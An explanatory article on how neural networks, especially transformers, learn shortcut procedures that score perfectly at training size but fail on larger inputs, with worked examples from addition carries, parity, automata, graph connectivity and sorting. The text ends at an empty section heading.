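# Detecting when a neural network has learned a shortcut that fails on larger inputs

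## What is a shortcut, and why can a perfect test score hide one?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the right answers on examples of a task, so nobody writes out the procedure the network follows. For some tasks a person could write the procedure in a few lines, such as sorting a list, adding two numbers, checking that every bracket closes, or finding whether a path joins two points of a graph. The inputs to these tasks can be any size, but training covers only small ones. A network can therefore learn a procedure that is not quite right but still gives correct answers on small inputs, and the error can go unnoticed until someone tries a larger one.

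Most of the exact evidence on the problem comes from small networks and simple tasks, because the correct answer to any question in these tasks is easy to compute.

### The basic terms

A task here is a single rule that determines the right answer for inputs of every size n. For example, addition follows the same rule for two-digit and two-million-digit numbers. The *training size* is the size of the largest input the network saw in training, such as the longest list, the number with the most digits, or the biggest graph. An *in-distribution test* uses new examples drawn the same way and at the same sizes as the training examples.

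*Length generalization* means staying correct on inputs longer than those seen in training. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) describe the ideal as accuracy on strings of any length after training on a finite sample of bounded length. Experiments can only test a limited range of lengths. For example, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains on lengths below 20 and tests extrapolation at lengths 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 60, counting an answer as correct only if every symbol in it is right.

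A *shortcut* is a learned procedure that gives right answers on nearly all inputs up to the training size but differs from the intended algorithm on other inputs. A *distinguishing input* is one on which the intended algorithm and a candidate shortcut give different answers. A perfect test score means only that the test contained no distinguishing input for the procedure the network learned.

Training also involves chance. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random starting weights or the order of the data, and networks that differ only in their seed can perform differently on larger inputs. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers from five seeds on the same data and got noticeably different accuracy on inputs beyond the training size.

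The transformer is the architecture behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (digits, words, brackets) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. It processes these lists in several rounds, called layers, each of which updates every list. Inside a layer, attention heads determine which earlier positions each position reads from. They are the only component that moves information between positions (Quirke and Barez, 2023, *Understanding Addition in Transformers*). A small conventional network then processes each position on its own. Attention by itself is largely insensitive to token order, so most transformers add a positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the sequence. The transformer outputs one token at a time, left to right. This is awkward for addition because the leading digit comes first and can depend on a carry from the far right.

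### A carry that runs out

When a person adds two numbers by hand, a column whose digits sum to 10 or more sends a carry to the column on its left. If the digits in that column sum to 9, the carry raises the total to 10, so the column sends a carry too. With any other sum, the incoming carry doesn't change whether the column sends one. A carry can therefore pass only through columns whose digits sum to 9, and a long enough run of them can take it across the whole number.

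A network might do all this correctly, except that it can pass a carry through at most three consecutive columns that sum to 9. In 241,736 + 318,265, the units column starts a carry (6 + 5), the next three columns each sum to 9, and the network gives the right answer, 560,001. Changing one digit, to make the problem 241,736 + 358,265, puts four such columns in a row. The network fails to pass the carry out of the fourth, so it outputs 500,001 instead of 600,001.

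How often does this happen with random numbers? There are 100 equally likely pairs of digits (allowing leading zeros). Of these, 45 sum to 10 or more and 10 sum to exactly 9. So a column starts a carry with probability 0.45 and relays one with probability 0.1. A fatal chain needs a starting column followed by four relays, and begins at a given place with probability

0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45 × 0.0001 = 0.000045.

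In a ten-digit sum, the chain can begin at only six places, because it needs four more columns to its left. The failure rate is 6 × 0.000045 = 0.00027, or 2.7 sums in 10,000. The probability that this defective network gets a perfect score on a test of 1,000 random ten-digit sums is (1 − 0.00027)^1000, or about 0.76.

For n digits the failure rate is very nearly 1 − (1 − 0.000045)^(n − 4). (Two fatal chains cannot overlap, so the places are not quite independent, but the correction is too small to matter here.)

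| Digits in each number | Places where a fatal chain can begin | Random sums that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 6 | 0.027% |
| 100 | 96 | 0.43% |
| 1,000 | 996 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 9,996 | 36% |
| 100,000 | 99,996 | 99% |

The number of places grows from row to row, while the network and the chance of trouble at any one place stay the same.

A bigger random test may still not expose the shortcut. On ten thousand random ten-digit sums, the imaginary network would make at least one error about 93% of the time, but its score would still average 99.97%, and so few errors are easy to dismiss. Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers. The pass mark is 99% on 10,000 random pairs, which the imaginary network would easily exceed. One real entry, with 491 trained parameters, scores exactly 99.97%, but that score doesn't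 show where its errors fall. The contest's checking script also runs ten edge cases, including the longest possible carry chains, and any one of those chains would expose the shortcut.

Real networks have learned similar shortcuts. Quirke and Barez analyzed a one-layer transformer that added five-digit numbers. It handled 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry passes through one column that sums to 9, but did badly on 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry passes through two. In a follow-up, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), Quirke, Neo and Barez report that this design is about 99% accurate and give a sample error, 901 instead of 1001 for 555 + 446. They then trained deeper models, with two or three layers, on data with many more long chains of carries and, for subtraction, borrows. Of 46 models, 29 got fewer than ten questions wrong in a million. So the transformer architecture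 doesn't make this defect inevitable, though the tests used numbers of the same sizes as in training.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found a similar shortcut in two language models of seven billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. When they write the leading digit of a three-digit sum, they check only the next column for a carry. Most of their errors occur when that column sums to 9, as in 147 + 255, because the carry then depends on the last column and a model using this heuristic has to guess. The paper predicts 97.4% accuracy for the heuristic, but gives equal weight to all 19 possible column sums. Random digits sum to 9 more often than one time in 19, so the correct figure is nearer 95%. Without a worked example in the prompt, Mistral scored 94.6% and Gemma 97.1%. That fit is decent but looser than the paper suggests, and the pattern of errors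 is better evidence that the models use the heuristic.

### Finite data fit many rules

The shortcut makes no errors in the four-digit row of the table. Someone could train the network on all 100 million pairs of numbers with up to four digits, test it on all of them again, and find no difference between the shortcut and true addition, because both give the same answers up to that size. The same is true of a rule that follows carries through at most four relays, or five, or fifty. All these rules fit the complete data perfectly, but only a rule with no limit is addition. Training on numbers with up to N digits eliminates rules with a limit below N − 1 relays, but every rule with a limit of N − 1 or more still fits the data.

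Computability theory has a stronger result of this kind. As Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, recount, E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no learning algorithm can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, even if the examples keep coming forever and the learner need only settle on the right rule eventually. Letting the learner choose its own questions does not help. The theorem covers the class of all computable functions, so it does not forbid learning addition in particular. What it rules out is a general method that needs no further information or assumption. When a network does learn the right rule from small cases, something besides the examples has tipped the balance, such as the architecture or a tendency of training to prefer some procedures over others. (The same gap opens for systems that learn to pursue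 goals, where it goes by the name of goal misgeneralization.)

As the carry example shows, a kind of input that is rare at one size can be common at another. If it is rare at the training size, a network can handle it badly with almost no increase in its training loss. In sorting, for example, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) found in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that lists of closely spaced numbers are rare at the training length and increasingly common beyond it.

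Longer random inputs don't always reveal the defect. Carry chains of a fixed length become common as numbers grow, but the chance that a carry crosses the entire number falls exponentially with the number of digits. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) used test sums constructed by hand, at least 500 for each chain length, because random sampling almost never produces the long chains.

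An older design, the Neural GPU, had the same problem. Papazov and colleagues note that it stayed accurate on random binary sums 100 times longer than those in training, but that later diagnostics found failures on long carries and symmetric inputs. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that only a few seeds and settings reached 2,000 digits, and that every trained model failed on some highly structured sums of a few digits. Both can be true because long carries are rare in random sums. In binary, a column starts a carry with probability 1/4 and passes one on with probability 1/2. A network that followed carries through at most 20 columns would therefore fail on only about 2.4 in 10,000 random sums of 2,000 binary digits, roughly the same failure rate as the decimal shortcut above at ten digits.

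### Memorising, approximating and running out of precision

A network may fail on large inputs because it memorised its training answers, not because it learned a shortcut. Such a network also fails on new questions at the training size, so an ordinary in-distribution test catches it. Quirke and Barez ruled out memorising because their network was trained on 1.8 million of 10 billion possible questions and still predicted the rest well. Similarly, the transformers in *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) learned to extract a single digit of a number written in another base, and scored 99.83% on combinations of number and base withheld from training. The paper treats this as evidence against memorising, but explicitly not as proof that the transformers learned a procedure that works without limit.

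An approximate procedure is harder to detect than memorization because it computes its answers, so it also works on inputs that weren't in the training data. It passes the in-distribution test but fails on distinguishing inputs (those where its answer differs from the correct procedure's), wherever they occur.

The remaining possibility is a correct procedure that runs with too little numerical precision. One hand-coded entry in the addition contest, with 36 parameters, uses attention to weight each digit by a power of ten, in effect packing the digits into one decimal number. This method is correct for numbers of any length, but a carry can depend on the very last digit, so ten-digit sums need about ten significant figures. Standard 32-bit arithmetic holds about seven, while the 64-bit arithmetic the entry uses holds about sixteen. On numbers well beyond sixteen digits, the same weights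 would start to fail even though the procedure they encode is correct.

Adding bits of precision would fix that network but not the one that drops carries after three relays, so it is a practical way to tell the two apart. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. They expect finite precision and noisy training to reduce accuracy somewhat at great lengths, and they treat separately the possibility that the network has learned a program that only approximates the target. Real hardware has finite precision, so no physical transformer computes addition for every n. It is more useful to check whether its errors begin where precision runs out or at much smaller n.

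### Fifteen digits, then twenty

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin gave an early demonstration on real models in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021). They trained T5, a family of language models already trained on ordinary text, to add and subtract. To make the task easier, they marked each digit with its place value, so 832 became "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". After training on numbers of up to 15 digits, models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters scored zero on 20-digit numbers.

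When trained and tested on numbers of up to 60 digits, models of all sizes got at least 99.8% of sums right. When they were trained on up to 50 digits and tested on 60, accuracy did not rise steadily with size: the 220-million-parameter model got 86.2%, the 770-million model 44.2% and the 3-billion model 98.8%. More data did not fix the 770-million model's errors either. Trained on up to 30 digits and tested on 60, it scored between 20% and 50% whether it had 100,000 examples or ten million. Changing the data seed could shift the result by 20 to 40 percentage points. Accuracy within the training range always climbed to 100%, while accuracy beyond it began to fall after some number of training steps, so the in-distribution score alone would not have revealed the problem.

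The carry chain is the easiest shortcut to calculate with, but a network can fail in other ways. Nogueira and colleagues print an example in which a model trained on 30 digits was given 60-digit numbers. It wrote the place markers in order from 10e60 to 10e38, then jumped to 10e27, leaving out ten columns. Later findings conflict on how much carries matter. In *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023), almost all failures on 20-digit sums involved at least three carries, two of them consecutive. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reports no significant difference between sums with and without long carries. The two sets of experiments encoded position differently, so both findings may well hold.

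Networks have since passed the 15-to-20-digit limit, but only with special techniques. Zhou and colleagues added labels that mark which digits belong together and had the network write its answer in reverse, units first. Most runs trained on more than 40 digits then solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. The 2024 experiments reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits with a better positional encoding. Papazov and colleagues estimate that all such techniques extend transformers to between two and seven times the training length. Without them, little has changed. In *Rational Transductors* (2026), a standard transformer trained on short sums scored 0% at 100 digits.

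Changing what the network learns from produced much larger gains. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), Mamba and LSTM networks, which process a sequence step by step with a running memory, added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly after training on five-digit demonstrations. Papazov and colleagues trained small step-by-step controllers on sums of at most three digits, and these reached the test's limit of 5,000 digits. Their training examples record each symbol the controller should read or write and each move it should make. Gold's barrier does not apply to such data, because a rule has to match the working as well as the answer.

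## Why does training settle on a shortcut when the algorithm is within reach?

Most training data contain questions and answers but not the steps between them. A transformer that must answer at once could not carry out every step of the usual method on long inputs anyway, because the number of steps grows with the input while the number of layers is fixed. It has to use a different method, which may still be correct.

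### A hundred steps in a few layers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied the problem with finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time, and a table gives its next state from its present state and the symbol it has just read:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where q_t is the state after t symbols, σ_t is the t-th symbol and δ is the table. Tracking the carry in a long sum takes an automaton with two states, "carry" and "no carry". Checking parity, meaning whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, also takes two: the machine changes state at every 1 and stays put at every 0. A robot in a corridor of n cells, which steps left or right on command and stays where it is when it meets a wall, is an automaton with n states.

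The obvious way to run an automaton on T symbols takes T sequential steps. Recurrent networks such as the LSTM can do this, but a transformer would need T layers, and real ones have far fewer. Liu and colleagues define a "shortcut" as a solution whose depth grows more slowly than T and which still gives the right state at every position of every sequence of length T. Such a shortcut is a parallel solution, and it may or may not fail on inputs longer than T.

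Parallel solutions work by combining symbols before the state is known. In parity, a 1 swaps odd and even, and a 0 leaves them alone. A network can work out the combined effect of two neighbouring symbols without knowing what came earlier (two 1s, for example, cancel out). One layer combines the symbols in pairs, the next combines the pairs into fours, and so on, so three layers cover 8 symbols and ten cover 1,024. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can run any finite automaton this way, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found this method in trained models. Their models tracked the order of a set of objects through a series of shuffles, and the number of consecutive shuffles combined at a position grew exponentially with each layer.

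Many automata need even less depth. For those that mathematicians call solvable, the depth depends only on the number of states, however long the sequence. The proof uses a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which splits such an automaton into counters that wrap around like a clock and memory cells that hold the last value written to them. A single transformer layer can imitate either component. The corridor robot takes two layers, however long the corridor. The exceptions are automata complex enough to generate, for example, all the even rearrangements of five objects. Running one of those at constant depth would disprove the widely believed conjecture that the circuit classes TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

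This shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers of 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 symbols. For each automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. The networks saw at most a million of at least 2^100 possible sequences, so they cannot have memorised the answers.

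### Parity from a table of counts

Parity has an especially shallow parallel solution. An attention head that gives every position equal weight averages the symbols, which amounts to counting the 1s. The feed-forward network after it then has to turn the count into "odd" or "even". In Liu and colleagues' construction, it does so by memorising a table with a separate answer for each count, such as "odd" for 47. A table covering counts from 0 to T gives the right answer for every string of up to T symbols, but it has no rule for extending those answers to larger counts.

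Random training strings leave many entries blank even below T. If each symbol in a string of length 100 is set by a fair coin flip, the string has about 50 1s, and fewer than one string in a million has a count outside the range 26 to 74. Suppose a network learns from a million such strings to give the parity of the whole string. It fills in its table from about 26 to 74 and has almost no evidence about the other counts, yet it scores nearly 100% on new strings from the same source. If each symbol is instead a 1 with probability 0.8, roughly nine strings in ten have a count of at least 75, and the network can only guess on those. It also has to guess on nearly all fair-coin strings of length 200, because their counts are almost always above 74.

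Liu and colleagues found this pattern in their networks. Accuracy fell as they moved the probability of a 1 away from 0.5, its value in the training data, and when they sorted the test strings by their number of 1s, the errors occurred at unfamiliar counts. (The networks reported the parity after every symbol, so training did include small counts, but mostly near the start of a string.) Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position labels during training helped but did not eliminate this drop, so unfamiliar positions were only part of the cause.

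An LSTM stayed perfect on all these tests, as did a transformer that output each state before moving on to the next and had its attention biased towards recent symbols. This transformer works step by step instead of using the parallel solution, so it is slower.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs an ordinary four-layer transformer that computes parity at every length with one fixed set of weights and no written intermediate steps. It also proves that one layer is never enough. Flipping any symbol of a string changes its parity, so all n symbols matter. For a function that a one-layer transformer computes, the average number of symbols that matter in this way grows only about as fast as √n. The theorem does not rule out the one-layer counting solution, because that solution's feed-forward network becomes wider as T grows.

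A transformer can represent the exact rule, but training may miss it, partly because the weights that implement such rules can occupy very little of the space of possible weights. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculated the fraction of a one-layer transformer's weight settings, within a fixed range, that solve a task on every input of length n. They also trained networks on lengths up to 51 and tested them at ten times that length, where guessing would score about 50%.

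| Task | Fraction of weight settings that are exact at length n | Accuracy at ten times the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Return the first symbol | does not shrink | 100% |
| Say whether 1s are in the majority | shrinks like 1/(n log n) | 83% |
| Return the symbol at a given position | shrinks like 1/n³ | 60% |
| Parity | zero once n is more than one above the feed-forward width | not trained |

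For the majority task, the network has to place one threshold between two neighbouring counts, and the gap between them shrinks as a share of n as n grows. Parity needs a threshold between every pair of neighbouring counts, and a fixed number of units cannot supply them all. When Zhu and Chiang redesigned the network for the third task so that the fraction shrank only like 1/n, accuracy rose from 60% to 85%. The majority task was an exception. Adding a positional encoding to its network, which had none, made the fraction shrink faster, but accuracy still rose slightly, to 88%.

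Training also follows the loss downhill from its starting weights rather than sampling weights at random, so the share of possible weights that implement a solution can't alone determine whether training finds it. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) still lists as an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts like those of Liu and colleagues over other solutions. For one task, however, there is now a fairly detailed account of how the training data determine which solution the network learns.

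### Two chains and two cliques

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are linked by edges. In the graph connectivity task, a network must predict for every pair of nodes whether a path joins them. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs, using each graph once. Each graph had 20 nodes, and each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. A graph counted as correct only if the network got every pair right, and accuracy on new random graphs was almost perfect.

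Ye and colleagues then tried two simple kinds of graph. One consisted of two separate chains of ten nodes each, and the other of two separate cliques of ten nodes each (in a clique, every node links to every other). The score fell to nearly zero on both. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

These test graphs have 20 nodes, like the training graphs, because the network accepts no other size. They differ from the training graphs in shape, and above all in diameter, the greatest distance in steps between any two connected nodes. The chains have diameter 9 and the cliques have diameter 1. The failure on cliques is more surprising, because every connected pair in a clique is directly linked, so the correct output is identical to the input.

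Ye and colleagues show that two layers are enough for the chains. A graph can be written as a matrix A, with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j are linked, and 1s along the diagonal so that every node also links to itself. The matrix-powering algorithm computes A^k, which has a positive entry wherever two nodes lie within k steps of each other. For a large enough k, the positive entries correspond exactly to the connected pairs.

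Attention can compute these powers quickly. Suppose each node has a list of all the nodes within m steps of it. An attention head can compare two nodes' lists and give a positive score if they overlap, which happens when the nodes are at most 2m steps apart. Each node then adds the lists of all the nodes with a positive score to its own. Those lists reach m steps further, so its list now covers 3m steps. In matrix terms, A^m becomes A^(2m) · A^m = A^(3m). The input covers one step, so one layer reaches 3 steps, two layers reach 9, and L layers reach 3^L.

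Ye and colleagues call 3^L the network's capacity. They prove that some setting of the weights solves every graph up to that diameter, and that any network with non-negative weights fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. Trained networks showed the same limit. Two-layer networks on 24-node graphs were at least 99% accurate for pairs up to 9 steps apart and unreliable beyond that, and for three-layer networks on 64-node graphs the limit was 27 steps. The two chains have diameter 9, exactly the limit for two layers, so the network that failed on them could have solved them with different weights.

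### An algorithm and a degree counter in the same weights

Renaming the nodes of a graph does not change which of them are connected, and the trained networks quickly came to respect this symmetry. A weight matrix that respects it has only two ways to relate nodes: it can match each node with itself, or it can lump all nodes together. Ye and colleagues prove that each layer's weights must then have the form

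W = P ⊗ I + Q ⊗ J,

where I is the identity matrix, J is a matrix filled with 1s, and P and Q are small matrices of trainable numbers. (The symbol ⊗ means that each entry of P multiplies a whole copy of I, and each entry of Q a whole copy of J.)

The part with I, the algorithmic channel, passes information only between nodes whose lists overlap, so it computes powers of A. The part with J, the heuristic channel, adds up a node's edges regardless of where they lead, which gives the node's degree, or number of neighbours. It scores two nodes as connected if both have high degrees.

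The degree rule is a decent guess on random graphs. With 20 nodes and an 8% chance of each edge, a node has about 1.5 neighbours on average, and the graph usually has one large cluster and some fragments. Two nodes with several neighbours each are probably both in the large cluster. The rule is useless on the two cliques because each of the 20 nodes has nine neighbours, whichever clique it is in. It also fails on the two chains, where 16 of the 20 nodes have exactly two neighbours.

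The trained networks contain a mixture of both channels, and the balance between them shifts as training goes on. Let φ be the probability that the network currently gives to a pair being connected. Strengthening the heuristic channel raises φ for many pairs at once, rightly or wrongly. In the loss function that Ye and colleagues analyse, each unconnected pair that it raises carries a penalty of 1, and each connected pair brings a reward of

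(1 − φ)/φ,

with both figures weighted by how strongly the pair responds. The reward is 9 when φ is 0.1, 1 when φ is 0.5, and only 0.11 when φ is 0.9.

Early in training, φ is low for nearly all pairs, so the rewards far outweigh the penalties and both channels grow. In a one-layer network, this phase took about 200 of 10,000 training steps. By the end of it, the easy connected pairs have φ close to 1 and provide little further reward for the heuristic. In the second phase, whether the heuristic grows or shrinks depends on the training data. Unconnected pairs, which occur in graphs with several separate pieces, keep weakening it. Connected pairs more than 3^L steps apart strongly reinforce it, because the algorithmic channel gives them a score of exactly zero, so without the heuristic their φ stays tiny and the reward stays large. A graph that is all in one piece has no unconnected pairs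 to counteract this reinforcement.

Training can pass over an algorithm that the network can represent when some training graphs exceed the network's capacity. On those graphs, the algorithm gives wrong answers for distant pairs of nodes, while the degree rule gives right ones. The degree rule therefore lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps it, and the network also applies it to graphs where it causes errors.

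### Choosing the training graphs

If graphs beyond capacity favor the heuristic, removing them from the training data should help the network learn the algorithm. Ye and colleagues first tried this on one-layer networks with eight-node graphs, where the capacity is 3. When they trained only on graphs of diameter 3 or less, the algorithmic channel's share of the weights (measured by squared size) rose to nearly 100%.

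A cutoff can remove too many graphs. With the cutoff at diameter 2, the networks solved the shorter of two sizes of test chain but failed on the longer. With the cutoff at 4, they did poorly on both. A cutoff at exactly 3 worked best, which excludes every graph beyond the network's capacity but keeps those that need all of it. Networks trained with a few graphs beyond capacity still scored perfectly on separate chains as long as the algorithmic channel held more than roughly 90% of the weights.

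The need for graphs at capacity may also explain why extra layers did not stop the original networks from learning the heuristic. Three layers reach 27 steps, and a 20-node graph has a diameter of at most 19. No training graph exceeded a three-layer network's capacity, so by the gradient argument alone the network should have learned the algorithm instead. But because every graph was below capacity, the network never had to use its full reach.

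The remedy also worked for standard transformers. A two-layer network trained on 20-node graphs of diameter at most 9 succeeded on the two chains, where the earlier network had failed, and did better on the two cliques. Unlike most language models, though, these networks used a normalised ReLU in their attention, which is simpler than the usual softmax.

The proofs rest on stronger simplifications. They concern a "disentangled" transformer, which has no feed-forward networks and appends each layer's output to the earlier ones instead of adding it to them. They assume non-negative weights, and the analysis of training also assumes that the weights already have the two-channel form. The proof of the upper limit needs at least 23 nodes for a two-layer network, slightly more than the 20 in the main experiment. The trained networks hit the limit of 3^L even though their weights could be negative,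 so the non-negativity assumption looks fairly harmless here.

A more serious gap is that the theorem on eliminating the heuristic assumes that penalties outweigh rewards at the point where training ends. Restricting the diameters makes this more likely, but the proof doesn't show that the restriction is sufficient. The case for the remedy therefore also depends on the experiments.

The remedy also requires knowing the network's capacity and measuring how much of it each example needs. For graphs, a formula gives the capacity and a shortest-path calculation measures what each example needs, but few real tasks come with either. The remedy also doesn't increase the network's capacity, so a two-layer network that has learned pure matrix powering still misses every connected pair more than nine steps apart.

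### The same choice in other tasks

In the graph task, some training examples favour the heuristic. Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a copying task in which every training example fits the heuristic and the algorithm equally well. Each sequence contains a trigger token twice, and the network must output the token that followed the first trigger. It can do this with an induction head, a mechanism that searches back for the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. But in the training sequences, the filler before the first trigger was always as long as the filler between the answer and the second trigger, so a network could go by position instead. If the second trigger is at position 9, for example, the answer is at position 5. Only a sequence with unequal stretches of filler is a distinguishing input, and the training data had none.

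Which rule won depended on how much the length of the filler varied. The positional rule needs a separate association for each length (9 goes to 5, 11 goes to 6, 13 goes to 7), so variety spreads its training signal thin. The searching rule is the same at every length, and every example strengthens it. Kawata and colleagues measure the balance with the ratio

R = max(q_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ(q_ℓ/ℓ),

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences whose filler has length ℓ. If all fillers have the same length, R is 1. If the lengths are spread evenly from 3 to 8, R is about 0.27, and from 10 to 15 it is about 0.20, so longer sequences help as well as more varied ones. For a one-layer transformer, they prove that the searching rule wins when R is below a threshold, and that the network fails on some sequences when R is well above it. The threshold falls as the number of different trigger tokens rises.

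That proof covers only one large training step for each of two weight matrices. Three-layer transformers trained in the ordinary way showed the same trend, though the changeover was less sharp.

Varied training data can also lead a network to a shortcut. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 from scratch on multi-step arithmetic problems without written working. Models trained on problems with a fixed pattern learned to reason step by step internally and stayed accurate outside the training distribution. Models trained on problems without a fixed pattern tended to overfit one particular pattern and failed on others. Possibly, as with the graphs, varied problems require more computation than the network can do in a single pass, so it learns a rule of thumb instead. If so, variety helps when it makes a false cue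 unreliable, but it hurts when the network can no longer carry out the real algorithm.

Training can also steer a network more directly. In the shuffling task of Li and colleagues, some models used only the pairing method. Others first computed whether the combined shuffle was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used a version of the pairing method to choose among the rest. Models of this second type had trouble making the remaining computation robust, and some did much worse on long sequences. Chance in training largely determined which method a model learned, but training on an intermediate task designed to encourage or discourage the odd-or-even step could influence which one it learned.

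Difficult examples can also prevent a network from learning any algorithm. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a transformer that receives two chains and a starting node and must find the end of the right chain. It may write down one node at a time, and it earns a reward only for the correct final answer. A network can earn that reward by wandering back and forth along the chain until it happens to reach the end. For a simplified one-layer transformer, the paper proves that training still leads to a direct walk along the chain, provided that enough of the training problems start near its end. The network can then complete longer walks than any in training. If the share of these easy problems vanishes, the network's behaviour hardly changes even after a training time exponential in the length of the chain.

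## What goes wrong inside a network when the input grows?

Gatmiry and colleagues trained many copies of one small transformer to sort, using the same lists in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. All the copies learned to sort lists of the training length perfectly, but on longer lists some stayed almost perfect while others failed.

### Sorting sixteen numbers

Each training example was a list of 16 different whole numbers between 1 and 256, in random order, followed by a separator. The network then had to write the numbers from smallest to largest, one at a time. To do this, it repeatedly had to find the next larger number in the list after the one it had just written. The transformer had two layers with one attention head each. It had no positional encoding, since the order of the input doesn't affect the answer.

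One attention layer is enough for this task in principle, so the second is not strictly needed. To see which networks used it, Gatmiry and colleagues ran an ablation, switching off the second layer's attention in each trained network and leaving everything else unchanged. For some seeds, the network still sorted every list correctly. For the others, accuracy on whole lists fell to about zero, and almost no network had accuracy in between. Switching off the first layer's attention reduced accuracy to zero in every network.

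The paper calls networks that can do without the second attention layer "single-stage" and networks that need it "two-stage". Only the two-stage networks sorted lists of every length almost perfectly, up to the longest possible list of all 256 numbers.

### Crowded lists

The numbers always come from the same range, so a longer list is also a denser one. Take a number in a list of K numbers drawn from 1 to N. The other K − 1 numbers are equally likely to be any of the remaining N − 1 values, so the chance that the next whole number is also in the list is

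(K − 1)/(N − 1).

For N = 256, this gives the following figures:

| Numbers in the list | Average gap between sorted neighbours | Chance that the next whole number is in the list | Chance that the next two both are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.1 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 32 | 7.8 | 12% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 4.0 | 25% | 6% |
| 128 | 2.0 | 50% | 25% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |

In training, a list of 16 numbers contains nearly one pair of neighbours, such as 41 and 42, on average (K(K − 1)/N = 0.94). But training lists almost never contain several numbers just above the one the network has written.

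Crowded inputs are a problem for single-stage networks because their one working attention head gives most of its weight to the correct next number but some to slightly larger ones, so it passes on a blend of several numbers. The prediction is right even in cases where the head gives the most weight to a wrong number. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore suggest that the head only picks out a set of candidates, and that the feed-forward networks after it select the right one. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers each receive more than 4% of the head's weight. At eight times that length, 8.7 numbers do, compared with 3.1 for the first head of a two-stage network.

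If crowding is the cause, single-stage networks should fail on crowded lists of any length, and they do. They cannot reliably sort a shuffled run of consecutive integers even when the list is short. In one set of experiments with networks trained on lists of 32, single-stage networks got 89% of the steps right on 32 consecutive integers, while two-stage networks got all of them right. If errors were independent, a network with 89% accuracy per step would sort the whole list correctly only about 3% of the time. The chance of such a list turning up in training is about 10^−39, so random testing at the training length would not reveal the defect.

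Training on longer lists fixes this weakness but creates another. Single-stage networks that were trained on lists of 64 numbers sorted consecutive integers perfectly. However, long lists seldom contain wide gaps, and every network failed abruptly once a gap exceeded some size. That size was smaller for networks trained on longer lists. A network can therefore fail on inputs that are either sparser or denser than its training data.

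### What the second layer adds

Two-stage networks split the work according to the gap between the current number and the next. With the second attention layer switched off, most of them still got every step with a gap of 1 right, but they could no longer sort an ordinary list. As the gap widens, the first head puts less weight on the unsorted list and more on the separator and numbers already written, which cannot be the answer.

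To check whether the two heads really do different jobs, Gatmiry and colleagues forced each head to attend to a number they chose and recorded whether the network then output that number. When they forced the second head, it did so nearly every time at larger gaps. For the first head, they changed only the direct route to the output, which bypasses the second head. The network then often output the chosen number at a gap of 1, but almost never at a gap of 20.

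At medium-sized gaps, the two heads work together. The first head attends most to the correct number about 86% of the time, and the second about 99.5%. The second does better partly because it has fewer numbers to search. It focuses on those between the current number and a rough upper limit set by the first head's output. When the current number was 250 and the researchers moved the first head's target upwards, the number that the second head attended to most also rose, usually stayed below the target, and levelled off near 300. A head that only has to rank the numbers in a narrow window can be much less accurate outside that window.

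The narrowed search probably matters less on very long lists. The pattern did not hold when the first head's target was very close to the current number, as it usually is in a dense list. In that case, the first head's ability to handle small gaps is the better explanation.

Both explanations apply to networks with one head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every network at the width they show was single-stage, and all of them generalized to longer lists. One-layer networks with two heads also generalized. The experiments show that a single head trained on sparse lists tends to learn a comparison that is too coarse for dense ones, and that a second head in the same layer or the next can make up for it. They do not show that sorting long lists takes two stages.

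### The luck of the starting weights

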